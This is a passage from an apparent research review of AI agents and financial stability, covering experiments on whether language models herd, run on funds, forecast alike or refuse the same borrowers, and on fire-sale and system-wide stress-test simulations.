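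Their data are less reassuring for 16 August 2007, the week after the heavy losses at quantitative hedge funds, when the dollar fell sharply against the yen. During the steepest falls, computers as a group were aggressively selling dollars, while people's purchases and sales nearly balanced. Part of the fall reversed after people began to buy. The computers may only have been the quickest to act on information that everyone had, so this doesn't show that they caused the fall. But a day like this would hardly affect a two-year average.

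In *Interactions among High-Frequency Traders* (2017), Evangelos Benos and three co-authors compared high-frequency trading firms in UK shares with a group of investment banks, using records that identified individual firms. The high-frequency firms' net purchases, positions and trading volumes moved together significantly more than the banks' did.

The economists then checked whether the resulting price changes lasted. If joint buying raises a share from 500p to 505p and it stays there, the buyers were probably acting on real information about its value. If it slips back to 501p, most of the rise was price impact. The changes that followed the high-frequency firms' joint trading tended to last, so this trading mostly helped prices reflect information.

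Nobody knows an asset's true value in a live market, but this method partly solves that problem because the later price can stand in for it. The method works less well in a long slump. If forced selling keeps a price low for a month, a researcher who checks after an hour will wrongly conclude that the price fell because of new information about the asset's value.

*High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements* (2018), by Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues, examined extreme price changes in Nasdaq shares in 2008 and 2009. It found that high-frequency traders on balance traded against the move when a single share moved sharply, which steadied the price, but traded with the move when several shares moved sharply at once. In a stress test that shocked one share at a time, they would have appeared to stabilise prices.

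High-frequency traders are an imperfect guide to AI agents at investment funds. These traders usually hold small positions, so they have little to sell in a fire sale, unlike the ten funds in the bond example.

### Trading during ChatGPT outages

Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao used ChatGPT outages as a natural experiment in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2025), since the outages usually have nothing to do with the stock market. Share trading volume fell significantly during outages, especially for companies that had just released news. So some investors were already relying on ChatGPT to interpret news before they traded, although the chatbot placed no orders. A survey of which agents have authority to trade would miss this influence.

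Dealers' spreads, the gaps between their buying and selling prices, also narrowed during outages. Dealers widen their spreads when they fear that customers know more than they do, so the economists inferred that well-informed trading fell while ChatGPT was down.

The fall in volume doesn't show that ChatGPT's users trade alike. If 100 users stop trading, volume drops by the same amount whether all of them would have bought or half would have bought and half sold. The study also found that prices varied less during outages, which could mean the users normally push prices in one direction together. But prices would also vary less if investors were slower to act on news. A fault elsewhere on the internet could also complicate the comparison by disabling a broker's website at the same time as ChatGPT.

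In *Generative AI and Asset Management*, first released in 2024, Jinfei Sheng and three co-authors estimated how much investment companies use generative AI. They used ChatGPT to extract information from companies' earnings calls, then measured how well that information explained changes in each investment company's portfolio. By this measure, hedge funds' use of generative AI rose sharply after ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Hedge funds that adopted it earned 2% to 4% a year more than those that didn't, after adjusting for risk.

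The comparison shows a benefit from AI only if adopters would otherwise have performed like the other funds, and early adopters may well have been improving in other ways. Still, results like these give other funds a reason to copy the adopters, which is how Hall expected trading methods to converge. The portfolio data are quarterly, so they can't show whether the adopters would sell during the same hour.

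Most evidence on ordinary investors comes from an older kind of automated adviser. In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi studied a portfolio tool that an Indian brokerage offered its clients. Clients who used it became less prone to chase trends, which should make their trading less procyclical. Those who had held only a few stocks also diversified more, but this may have made clients' portfolios more alike, as diversification does for banks in Wagner's model.

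### What trade records leave out

European rules that took effect in 2018 require investment firms to report whether a person or an algorithm made the decision behind a trade, and to identify the algorithm with a code. But each firm chooses its own codes. If two funds run the same language model, one might report it as "A17" and the other as "BOND-3", and a regulator could not connect them. When a person and an algorithm both contribute, the firm reports whichever was primarily responsible. If a manager sells on a chatbot's advice, the firm may therefore report only the manager.

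Even knowing which model each agent uses would not be enough to predict which agents will act alike. Two agents built on the same model may act differently if one is prompted to protect capital and the other to look for bargains, and agents built on different models may act alike because they read the same news feed. A supervisor who sees 100 accounts sell together can't tell from trade records whether they shared a model, a feed or a loss limit. Varying the loss limits across accounts would do little good if the cause was the model.

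Academic tests of trading agents don't fill the gap. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 language-model trading systems that researchers had tested on historical data, in simulations or in live markets. Only 47 of the 80 studies reported explicit trading costs, and only 50 reported separating their data by date, which helps keep later information out of the test. Historical tests also can't show what would happen if a hundred agents placed the same order, because past prices don't respond to an agent's orders.

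Supervisors could use outages to identify some of the accounts that share an AI supplier. If 30 of 100 accounts stop trading whenever one supplier's service fails, those 30 probably depend on it, and a supervisor could check whether they also trade alike on other days. This method would miss firms that have a backup supplier or run a downloaded model on their own computers.

Since 2018, larger US mortgage lenders have had to report the name of any automated underwriting system that assessed an application, and the result it gave. A regulator can use those reports to compare how lenders that share a system treat their applicants. Trade records lack equivalent information, so a similar comparison for trading would need something like a register of models, in which each name refers to the same model at every firm.

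## Experiments on whether AI agents decide alike

Researchers can seldom tell from trade records why a group of accounts sold together. In an experiment, they control what each agent knows, so they can distinguish copying from similar responses to the same information. In most of the experiments below, agents make decisions in a fixed task and don't trade with one another.

### Do language models follow the crowd?

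In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) replaced people with language models in a herding experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino first ran with 32 professionals from financial firms in London. Participants trade an asset that starts at a price of 50 and will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the earlier trades and receives a private signal about the asset's value that is right 70% of the time. In each period, a computer picks one participant to trade, then adjusts the price by a formula.

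Hansen and Lee gave the same instructions to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model filled all eight seats in four sessions of eight rounds and stated what it would do in response to either signal.

In the first version of the game, the price fully reflects what earlier trades reveal, so participants should always buy on good news and sell on bad. Someone who gets bad news but buys because others have been buying is imitating, and loses money on average. The professionals imitated in about 5% of their decisions and the models never did. The models bought on good news and sold on bad in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals.

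In the second version, following others can be profitable. News arrives only 15% of the time, so the price formula treats most trades as random and moves the price very little. But a trader who receives a signal knows that news has arrived and that 95% of the earlier trades came from people who also had signals. She can therefore learn more from those trades than from the price. Ignoring her own signal and following the other traders for this reason is called *optimal herding*.

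In an updated version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) give an example in which four purchases and one sale had moved the price only to 62. Claude 3.7 calculated that, given a bad signal, the asset had a 30% chance of being worth 100 and was therefore worth 30, so it chose to sell. But the purchases were strong evidence of good news. Combined with the bad signal, they implied a value of 83, so the model should have bought. Herding was optimal in about 37% of the models' decisions in this version, but they never herded. The professionals herded in about 4% of theirs. The models' independence was therefore partly a mistake, since they mostly ignored the information in other people's trades.

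Hansen and Lee then used the prompt to tell the models when herding was optimal. The models herded in 47% of decisions, and their average profit rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. A general instruction to make money seems not to have been enough, since models told to act as professional traders maximising their firm's profits behaved much as before. No real firm could tell its agent exactly when herding will be profitable. But a firm that trained an agent on trading profits would reward herding whenever it was profitable, so the agent might learn to herd without being told.

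The colours of the signals also mattered. The models did well when green meant good news and red meant bad. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours, Claude 3.5 got every decision wrong, buying on bad news and selling on good. Llama 3 sometimes began to follow the crowd, while Claude 3.7 behaved as before. In a market full of Claude 3.5 agents, all of them would have made the same mistake without copying one another. All four models are now old, and the most advanced of them handled the swap, so this mistake may well have disappeared.

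Other research on herding is mixed. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) is less reassuring about systems in which each model's decision becomes an input for other models. By contrast, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined an experiment that told a model how many others had chosen each answer to a question. The newest models recognised what the experiment was testing. When the agents held a round-table discussion instead, herding shrank, and in some set-ups it vanished. A model might also recognise Hansen and Lee's game, a published classic, and act like a textbook trader, which it might not do when managing a client's money.

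### Withdrawing money from a fund

A run gives agents a stronger reason to watch one another. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper from the European Central Bank (ECB), tested AI agents in a run on a mutual fund. The fund has 50 investors with one share each, and 30 of them can either redeem their share for 1 or stay invested. To pay out 1, the fund must sell assets worth 1.25. If $W$ investors redeem, each investor who stays receives

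$$\frac{50-1.25W}{50-W}\times 2\theta$$

where $\theta$ measures the fundamentals, meaning the underlying strength of the fund's investments. When $\theta$ is 0.6, staying pays 1.2 if nobody redeems, 1 if 20 investors redeem and 0.79 if all 29 of the other active investors do. Below 0.5, an investor should redeem whatever the others do. Above 0.77, she should stay whatever they do. In between, she should do what she expects most of the others to do.

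The economists compared two kinds of agent with the theory rather than with people. *Q-learning* agents learn by trial and error. Each keeps a running estimate of what redeeming and staying pay, usually picks the action with the higher estimate, and sometimes picks one at random. The economists trained 30 of them together for 500,000 rounds and repeated this 25 times. The language-model agents were 30 separate runs of DeepSeek's R1 model with identical prompts, and the economists repeated this set of runs three times.

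At first the fund could not default. The Q-learning agents all redeemed when $\theta$ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was above. The language-model agents also agreed when fundamentals were very weak or very strong, but when fundamentals were in between, some redeemed and others stayed.

The economists then made $\theta$ the probability that the fund's investments paid off, and agents that stayed got nothing if the investments failed. The average payoff from staying didn't change, and the language models behaved almost exactly as before. But the Q-learning agents now redeemed together at almost every level of $\theta$, including levels at which staying was clearly better.

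This happened because of the *hot stove effect*, named after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and never sits on a cold one either. After each try, a Q-learning agent's new estimate is 90% of the old one plus 10% of the latest payoff. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.8 and nobody else redeems, so staying pays 1.6 on average. Five defaults in a row reduce an accurate estimate of 1.6 to 0.94, below the certain payoff of 1 from redeeming. The agent then redeems, and it can discover its mistake only through random experiments, which become rarer as training goes on. The chance that five given tries all end in default is only about 1 in 3,000, but training includes thousands of tries.

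Each agent that switches to redeeming also lowers the payoff from staying for the others. If the other 29 all redeem, staying pays only 1.05 on average, and a single default is enough to push an accurate estimate of that payoff below 1.

Q-learning is a very simple method, so the exact thresholds mean little for real trading systems. The mechanism is more worrying because it requires only a safe alternative, occasional large losses and an agent that gradually stops experimenting, and many trading problems could have all three.

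The language models, by contrast, split because the prompt gave them no reason to favor one assumption about the other investors over another. All of them interpreted the payoffs correctly. At $\theta=0.55$, some predicted that the others would stay, so they stayed too. Others predicted redemptions, treated both actions as equally likely or planned for the worst case, and they redeemed. The prompts were identical and the economists had set the models' randomness to its minimum, so tiny numerical differences between runs must have changed the reasoning.

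When the models received private noisy signals, each got its own estimate of $\theta$, which could be off by up to 0.05, instead of the exact value. A model with an estimate of 0.56 can infer that the others have estimates scattered around the same level, and that those with the lowest estimates are the most likely to redeem. Following this reasoning through leads to a single cut-off, about 0.57 here. Investors with estimates below it redeem, and those above it stay. At $\theta=0.55$, all 30 models now reasoned in terms of a cut-off.

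The agents still did not all act alike. Fourteen stayed and 16 redeemed, because their estimates of fundamentals differed. In *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, a summary for a general audience, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) wrote that private signals lead language models to take the same action. This is true only when fundamentals are far enough from the cut-off, or the signals precise enough, for nearly all estimates to fall on the same side. When estimates could be off by at most 0.01, redemptions switched sharply around the cut-off. In theory, nobody redeems at 0.59 and everybody does at 0.56, so a slight deterioration in fundamentals could cause a full run.

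All the language-model investors ran on the same model, so the experiment can't show whether investors using different models would agree. The forecasting studies below compare models directly.

### How many independent forecasters a panel is worth

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast the answers to 568 yes-or-no questions from the prediction website Metaculus. An error was the gap between a model's probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed these correlations. By the formula for the effective number of independent agents, the three models were equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters,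 and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1.3.

Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that comes from earlier research that used different questions, so the comparison may not be fair. If two forecasters separately conclude that an event has a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, both have an error of 0.7, although neither made a mistake. Some of the 0.77 therefore reflects events that nobody could have predicted. Some of it was probably avoidable, since the Metaculus crowd's errors were much smaller, though the crowd could update its forecasts as news arrived.

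Other studies count only whether an answer was right or wrong. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The correlation between copies ranged from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single agent, so there was no sign that combining them helped. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used nine different models to judge short texts in three sets of questions. The panel was equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent judges, and the last four judges together added only 0.22 to that number.

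| Panel | Average correlation of errors | Effective number | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models from different companies, forecasting events | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Ten copies of one model, answering yes-or-no questions | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Nine different models, judging short texts | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The table suggests that a panel of language models is usually worth far fewer forecasters than its size implies. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar limit when small models make rough estimates of unknown quantities. The table doesn't show that copies of one model are more independent than models from different companies, because the tasks and the definitions of an error differ.

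*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any claim of excessive agreement depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. Suppose half the questions are easy and each model gets 10% of them wrong, while half are hard and each model gets 50% wrong. Even if two models' errors are unrelated within each group, their errors will have a correlation of 0.19 overall, because both models do worse on the hard questions. A researcher who allows for difficulty would report no excess agreement. The raw correlation still matters for financial stability, since agents that all misjudge the same difficult situation will trade on it together, whatever the reason for their error.

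How similarly AI agents decide can depend on which models they use. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same background research on 113 forecasting questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 made very similar forecasts. Grok 4 differed more, as did an open OpenAI model that the researchers had trained further on forecasting. The most accurate combination of five forecasts they found contained two from the specially trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Excluding Grok lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other.

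Grok was the third most accurate model on its own, so a firm choosing a single model would probably have passed it over. If every firm chooses that way, the market loses the forecasts that differ most from the rest. The exact scores are uncertain because they come from 113 questions in one tournament, and the researchers trusted the ranking more than the sizes of the differences.

Using more capable models may not make agents' decisions more diverse. Ross and colleagues found that, in trading decisions, the residual correlation between two models rose with their capability, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. A supervisor who judged diversity by counting providers could therefore think a market was becoming more diverse while its agents were becoming more alike.

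### Do different models refuse the same borrowers?

A similar experiment for lending would give many models the same loan applications and count how many applicants every model refuses, which the closest studies do not measure.

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, gave eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI real US mortgage applications, changing only the applicant's race and credit score. The models showed similar patterns of bias against Black applicants. GPT-4 Turbo, the main model tested, had an approval rate 8.5 percentage points lower for Black applicants with average credit scores than for otherwise identical white applicants. The gap was 13.3 points among applicants with low scores, whom lenders were already most likely to refuse.

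Models with the same average bias may still refuse different people, since equal refusal rates are compatible with very different amounts of overlap. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) collected accuracy and fairness scores for ten models in loan approval, but such scores don't measure overlap either, because two equally accurate models can make mistakes about different borrowers.

Still, there is reason to expect a good deal of overlap, because models that have all learned conventional lending standards would tend to doubt the same applicants. GPT-4 Turbo gave credit scores the most weight, and the interest rates it suggested were strongly correlated with those real lenders had charged. Lenders' instructions could change this to some extent. When Bowen and colleagues told the model to use no bias, the racial gap in approvals disappeared and the gap in interest rates fell by about 60%. One sentence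 in a prompt can therefore change a model's decisions about a whole group of borrowers, and if several lenders bought the same software, its supplier could change all their decisions at once.

Studies of hiring come closer to measuring shared refusals. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, applicants who had made between 2 and 13 applications were considerably more likely to get the same result everywhere than they would have been by chance. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) connects correlated biases in language models to unequal rates of exclusion from every employer. It contrasts this with earlier evidence that discrimination by human recruiters varied a lot between employers, so an applicant rejected by one might do better at another. These findings concern job applicants, not borrowers. *Picking on the Same Person* found that sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people,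 while the effect of sharing a large general-purpose model depended on how developers had adapted it.

AI borrowers can also synchronise. *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (Li, 2026) tested whether the order of options on a menu could move a whole market's debt. Unlike a fixed task, the experiment let borrowers' trades move the price of their collateral. Each market had 15 borrowers, five from each of three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B). In each of 15 rounds, they could borrow to buy more of an asset, sell some of it to repay debt, or do nothing. Li ran 12 pairs of markets. In each pair, all borrowers in one market saw the options in the same order, while the order varied among borrowers in the other.

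When the shared menu listed borrowing first, all four markets ended with more debt than their pairs, and when it listed repayment first, all four ended with less. The borrowing-first markets finished with 58% more debt than the repayment-first markets, and Li calculated that the same fall in the asset's price would have caused about four times the losses.

Over all 12 pairs, average debt growth was almost the same whether or not borrowers shared a menu order, but debt growth varied about twice as much from market to market when they shared one. The theory of correlated decisions predicts this pattern. A test that reported only the average would have missed the effect.

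The mix of models was also less diverse than it looked. Llama made 86% of the purchases on credit and all the sales of collateral, while Qwen never traded. These are very small models by current standards, and larger ones may be less sensitive to the order of options in a menu. Uneven participation is probably a more general finding, and a supervisor who counts the models in a market could include some that rarely act.

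### Acting alike without copying

Hansen and Lee's models rarely followed the crowd, yet the forecasting studies found strong correlations between models. These results are compatible because Hansen and Lee gave each agent a separate private signal. Suppose 100 agents each follow their own signal, which is right 70% of the time, and the asset will turn out to be worth 100. About 70 get good news and buy, and about 30 get bad news and sell. Their errors are unrelated, so residual correlation is zero. Now suppose all 100 read the same news report, which is also right 70% of the time. They all buy or all sell, and 30% of the time they are all wrong, even though each agent still relies entirely on its own judgement.

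In one round of the herding experiment, every Claude 3.5 agent declined to trade on a bad signal when the price was 30, because each had calculated that the asset was worth exactly 30. If many agents in a real market shared a valuation, they would all stop buying at the same price.

Real agents fall somewhere between the two extremes, and how alike they act depends partly on how similarly they interpret the same material. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) had seven language models score companies' earnings calls on 13 measures. Analysts and investors did not disagree more after calls on which the models disagreed, so the differences seem to have come largely from the models and not from ambiguity in the calls. This is mildly good news for stability, since firms that use different models may get different signals from the same call.

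Funds whose AI agents rank stocks in broadly similar ways may still hold mostly different shares. *Quant-Arena* (2026) compared trading strategies that nine models had developed. The strategies' stock rankings had an average correlation of 0.47. But when each strategy picked its top 75 stocks, the average overlap between two lists was only 6.1% of all the stocks on either list, equivalent to about 9 stocks in common. The most similar pair, from Claude Opus and DeepSeek, had a correlation of 0.94 and about 39 stocks in common. Holding different shares gives less protection when the whole market falls. The Opus and DeepSeek strategies also both favored more volatile stocks, which could lose value together even where the two lists differed.

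Access to the same outside information can undo some of this variety. *One Size Fits None* (2026) asked four models to recommend portfolios for different clients, with and without web search. Search made every model's portfolios better diversified, but it also moved the GPT-5.4 models' recommendations towards a common set of products. Different clients therefore got more similar advice, which would mean more common positions in the market.

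How similarly AI agents act also depends on the decision they face. Copies of one model made highly correlated forecasting errors, but some copies of DeepSeek's R1 left the fund while others stayed, even with identical prompts. The models' choices in the fund differed only at intermediate fundamentals, where either choice could be right depending on what the other investors did. Those differences would offer little protection in a severe shock, because once fundamentals fell below 0.5, redeeming was the right choice for each investor and all 30 redeemed.

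## Agent-based and system-wide stress tests

In the fund experiment, the economists set in advance how much each withdrawal would cost the fund. In a real market, that cost depends on how far prices fall when many firms sell, and the fall may force other firms to sell too. Economists study this with *agent-based models*, simulations that compute market outcomes from the step-by-step actions of many participants. The agents in these models are usually banks or funds that follow a few fixed rules, not AI agents.

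### The simulation loop

Most simulations of fire sales repeat the same steps:

1. Lower the prices of some assets. This is the initial shock.
2. Subtract each firm's loss from its *equity*, the value of its assets minus its debts.
3. Check whether each firm still meets its constraints, such as a limit on its assets relative to its equity.
4. Calculate how much each firm must sell to meet them again.
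5. Add up the sales of each asset and lower its price according to its price impact.
6. Go back to step 2 with the new prices, and stop when no firm has to sell.

Suppose two firms each hold £100 million of the same bonds, funded by £95 million of debt and £5 million of equity, and each must keep its assets at 20 times its equity. The bonds' price falls 1%. Each firm loses £1 million and has £4 million of equity left, so it can hold only £80 million of bonds. It has £99 million, so it sells £19 million. If each £1 million of sales lowers the price by 0.05%, the combined sales of £38 million lower it by a further 1.9%. If only one firm had to sell, the price would fall by a further 0.95%.

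The 1.9% fall then costs each firm another £1.5 million, and the loop continues:

| Round | Each of two firms sells | Price falls | A lone seller sells | Price falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £19.0m | 1.90% | £19.0m | 0.95% |
| 2 | £28.9m | 2.89% | £14.4m | 0.72% |
| 3 | £27.2m | 2.72% | £8.9m | 0.44% |
| 4 | £10.8m | 1.08% | £4.7m | 0.23% |
| 5 | £2.0m | 0.20% | £2.2m | 0.11% |

Later rounds add little. With two sellers, the bonds end about 9.5% below their starting price and each firm has lost 93% of its equity. With one seller, the bonds end about 3.5% down. Adding a second seller doubles the first-round fall but more than triples the total fall caused by selling, because each firm also loses money on the other's sales and then has to sell more.

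These firms start with no equity to spare. Suppose instead that each has £7 million of equity and may hold bonds worth up to 20 times its equity. After the 1% fall, each has £99 million of bonds and £6 million of equity, a ratio of 16.5, so nobody sells. Sales begin only if the first fall exceeds 2.1%. But if the rule is to return to the original ratio of 14.3, each firm sells £13 million of bonds after the same 1% fall. The best-known studies of real banks reach different conclusions about which of these two rules they follow.

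### Fire sales at real banks

Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar (2011), in *Vulnerable Banks*, assumed that banks always return to a target ratio. They used the balance sheets of 90 European banks that the EBA published in July 2011, during the crisis over government debt. Each bank's sales then follow a simple formula:

$$\text{sales}=\text{assets}\times\frac{\text{debt}}{\text{equity}}\times\text{percentage loss on assets}$$

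For the firms in the first example, this gives £100 million × 19 × 1% = £19 million. Greenwood and colleagues also assumed that banks sell some of every asset they own, including loans, and that selling €10 billion of any asset lowers its price by 0.1%.

Greenwood and colleagues then simulated writing off half the government debt of Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain. The direct loss was 40% of the banks' combined equity, and a single round of fire sales added another 245%. That is hard to believe as a forecast, and it depends on banks being able and willing to sell off ordinary loans. When the researchers let banks sell only government bonds, the loss from fire sales dropped from 245% to 23% of equity.

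Two of their other results depend less on the exact numbers. The banks with the largest direct losses were mostly not the ones that lost most from other banks' sales, and the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.17. The German bank WestLB, for example, ranked 25th for direct losses but third for losses from other banks' sales. They also showed that splitting a bank into many smaller ones with the same asset mix and debt-to-equity ratio changes nothing, because the small banks together sell exactly what the large one would have.

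In their model, whether banks are safer with similar portfolios depends on the shock. If it hits assets that are hard to sell, banks are safer when each owns a bit of everything, because each can meet part of its need for cash by selling something liquid. If it hits liquid assets, banks with mixed portfolios also sell illiquid ones, so it is safer for separate banks to hold the illiquid assets.

*Fire sales, indirect contagion and systemic stress testing* (Cont and Schaanning, 2017) used data on the same 90 banks but assumed that a bank sells only when its assets exceed 33 times its equity. The bank then sells enough securities to bring the ratio down to 31.3, and never sells its loans. The loop of sales and falling prices always ends, usually after 5 to 10 rounds, because prices must fall far enough to use up the margin between 31.3 and 33 before the bank has to sell again. Under a fixed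 target, any fall in prices, however small, causes another sale.

They also estimated price impact separately for each type of asset. Selling €10 billion over four weeks lowered the price of US government bonds by about 0.002% and that of Portuguese government bonds by about 0.58%. In the first example, sellers received the price before their own sales lowered it. Cont and Schaanning more realistically assumed a price halfway between the old and the new, which would cost each firm in the example another £0.18 million in round one.

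One of their scenarios lowered the value of Spanish property loans. For small losses, banks sold little or nothing. Once the loss passed about 3%, losses from fire sales grew a hundredfold or more. At 5.5%, HSBC lost roughly €25 million on its own small holding of Spanish property loans and €2.7 billion because other banks were selling securities it also held. For moderately severe shocks, up to ten banks had enough equity to survive the direct loss but became insolvent after one round of fire sales. Others stayed solvent but ran out of securities to sell.

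A supervisor could reproduce the total loss by giving every bank a harsher scenario, but Cont and Schaanning showed that this would not reproduce how the losses were spread among banks. That depends on how much the banks' holdings overlap, which they measured for banks $i$ and $j$ as

$$\Omega_{ij}=\sum_k\frac{h_{ik}\,h_{jk}}{D_k}$$

where $h_{ik}$ is what bank $i$ holds of asset $k$, and $D_k$ is the market's depth, meaning the amount sold divided by the fraction by which the price falls. Suppose bank A holds €10 billion of a bond, bank B holds €20 billion and the depth is €1,000 billion. If B sells everything, the price falls 2% and A loses €0.2 billion, which is also what the formula gives. The measure needs only holdings and market depth, so a supervisor can calculate common positions in advance, weighted by how much harm they could do. Many pairs of European banks had no overlap at all,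 but every pair was linked through at least one other bank, so a second round of sales could in principle reach anyone.

Other estimates fall within this wide range. *Simulace „systémového“ rizika v důsledku náhlých výprodejů aktiv* (Pekárek, 2022), a Czech study that combined elements of the earlier models, found that fire sales added 69% to the aggregate losses in the EU's 2018 stress test. *Fire-Sale Spillovers and Systemic Risk* (Eisenbach and Duarte, 2014) estimated that a 1% fall in the asset values of US commercial banks in early 2013 would lead to fire-sale losses equal to 21% of the banks' capital.

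The final version, by Duarte and Eisenbach (2021), tracked this vulnerability over time. Their index began rising quickly in 2004 and had tripled by 2008. Most of the increase came from how fast firms adjusted their debts and how concentrated their illiquid assets were. An index like this could be useful even if its level is wrong, since a supervisor might act on a rapid rise.

### Several channels at once

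Firms also hurt one another by defaulting on loans or refusing to renew them. A fund with £5 million of cash can cover either a £3 million margin call or the repayment of a £4 million loan that its lender won't renew. If both happen in the same week, it must sell assets, which a simulation of either problem alone would not show.

*Foundations of system-wide financial stress testing with heterogeneous institutions*, a 2020 Bank of England working paper by J. Doyne Farmer and three co-authors, presents a framework for modelling a financial system through its institutions, contracts, markets, constraints and behaviour. Farmer and his co-authors used it to simulate the European financial system with several channels of contagion operating together. They found that the same results from tests of individual banks could occur in a stable or an unstable system, depending on how strongly the system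 amplified shocks. Regulators who set banks' capital buffers without a system-wide test could therefore make them far too small.

Banks' willingness to use those buffers also mattered a great deal. If the firms with £7 million of equity let their spare equity absorb the 1% fall, none of them sells, but if they try to preserve it, each sells £13 million. A regulator could require larger buffers and get little benefit if banks, or the software managing their portfolios, would not use them.

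Researchers at the Bank of England and University College London simulated fire sales across UK banks, insurers and funds. In the simulation, regulation forced the banks and some of the insurers to sell, while investor withdrawals forced the funds to sell. According to Finadium, they found that models that ignore the assets these sectors hold in common, as bank-only models do, can severely underestimate losses.

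### A direct test of model diversity

Unlike those studies, *A simulation of the insurance industry*, by Torsten Heinrich, Juan Sabuco and Farmer, varied how many risk models firms used. Its simulated insurers collect premiums, pay claims after catastrophes and use risk models to decide how much business they can safely take on. Each model misses different risks. The economists simulated the same industry with one, two, three or four models in use.

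Suppose one model underestimates hurricanes, another earthquakes, a third floods and a fourth wildfires. If every insurer uses the first, a bad hurricane season leaves them all short of capital. If insurers are spread evenly over the four models, about a quarter are short, and the rest can keep paying claims and selling policies. In the simulation, having too few models led to more defaults and more unpaid claims, and lowered the industry's profits. Reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

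This is probably the clearest simulated evidence that variety among models can protect a financial industry. It applies more directly to mistakes that firms share than to fire sales, because traders' beliefs change prices but insurers' beliefs don't change the damage a hurricane does. The models compared were also of similar quality. A regulator who wanted four models in use instead of one might have to accept some that were worse, and the simulation doesn't show how much accuracy would be worth giving up.

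### Simulating the order book

The fire-sale models take price impact as given. A simulated *order book*, the list of offers to buy and sell waiting on an exchange, can produce it instead. In the simulation, a sale moves the price further when buyers withdraw. If buyers want 100 contracts at each price, a sale of 500 uses up the offers to buy at five prices, but if they want only 20 at each, the same sale uses up the offers at 25 prices.

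Mark Paddrik and five co-authors built such a model of the E-mini market in *An agent based model of the E-Mini S&P 500 applied to flash crash analysis* (2012). Their simulated traders placed orders at random, but at speeds and prices typical of the real groups they represented, such as high-frequency traders and market makers. Price changes and volatility in the simulated market were similar to those in the real one. They then used the model to run experiments on the crash of May 2010, and interpreted the results as confirming the leading explanation, that a large automated sale had triggered the crash.

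The experiments show that such a sale could have caused a crash, but they don't show that it did. Traders without strategies are a better approximation here than one might expect, because Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual habits as prices fell. Traders without strategies are a poor guide to the second crisis that afternoon, when firms' systems paused in response to price movements. Simulations in which language models make the trades allow for more complicated reactions but are harder to explain.

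### Asking the firms

In its first system-wide exploratory scenario, the Bank of England asked firms what they would do at steps 3 and 4 instead of assuming their behaviour. The participants were large banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds, asset managers and clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a trade and collect collateral from both. Together, the participants accounted for more than 60% of trading in UK government bonds (gilts) and over 90% of the market in pension schemes' leveraged LDI funds.

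According to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario*, the first round began in November 2023. Funds and insurers said what they would do each day and why. Banks said how much they would lend and what they would buy, and all participants estimated the collateral they would post or receive. The Bank compared the answers, scaled them up to the whole market and checked them against its own model. It published its first observations in June 2024, then ran the second round.

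Firms predicted one another's responses well when a contract or a simple calculation determined them, but much less well when they depended on someone's judgement. For example, more than half of the participating fund managers regarded extra repo borrowing as a way to raise cash urgently, but the Bank of England found that more than a third of these managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have lent more. The banks had the money to lend but held back because they worried about whether borrowers would repay.

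Firms also misjudged *initial margin*, the collateral that clearing houses demand against possible future losses. The typical clearing member's forecast was nine times the clearing house's own. Members had extrapolated from recent crises, but the clearing houses' models already included those crises, so the margin they demanded rose little. After a few calm years, members could instead forecast too little margin. The Bank saw a more general danger in firms relying on recent data. As old crises drop out of the data, many firms' risk limits may loosen together, then tighten together in the next crisis.

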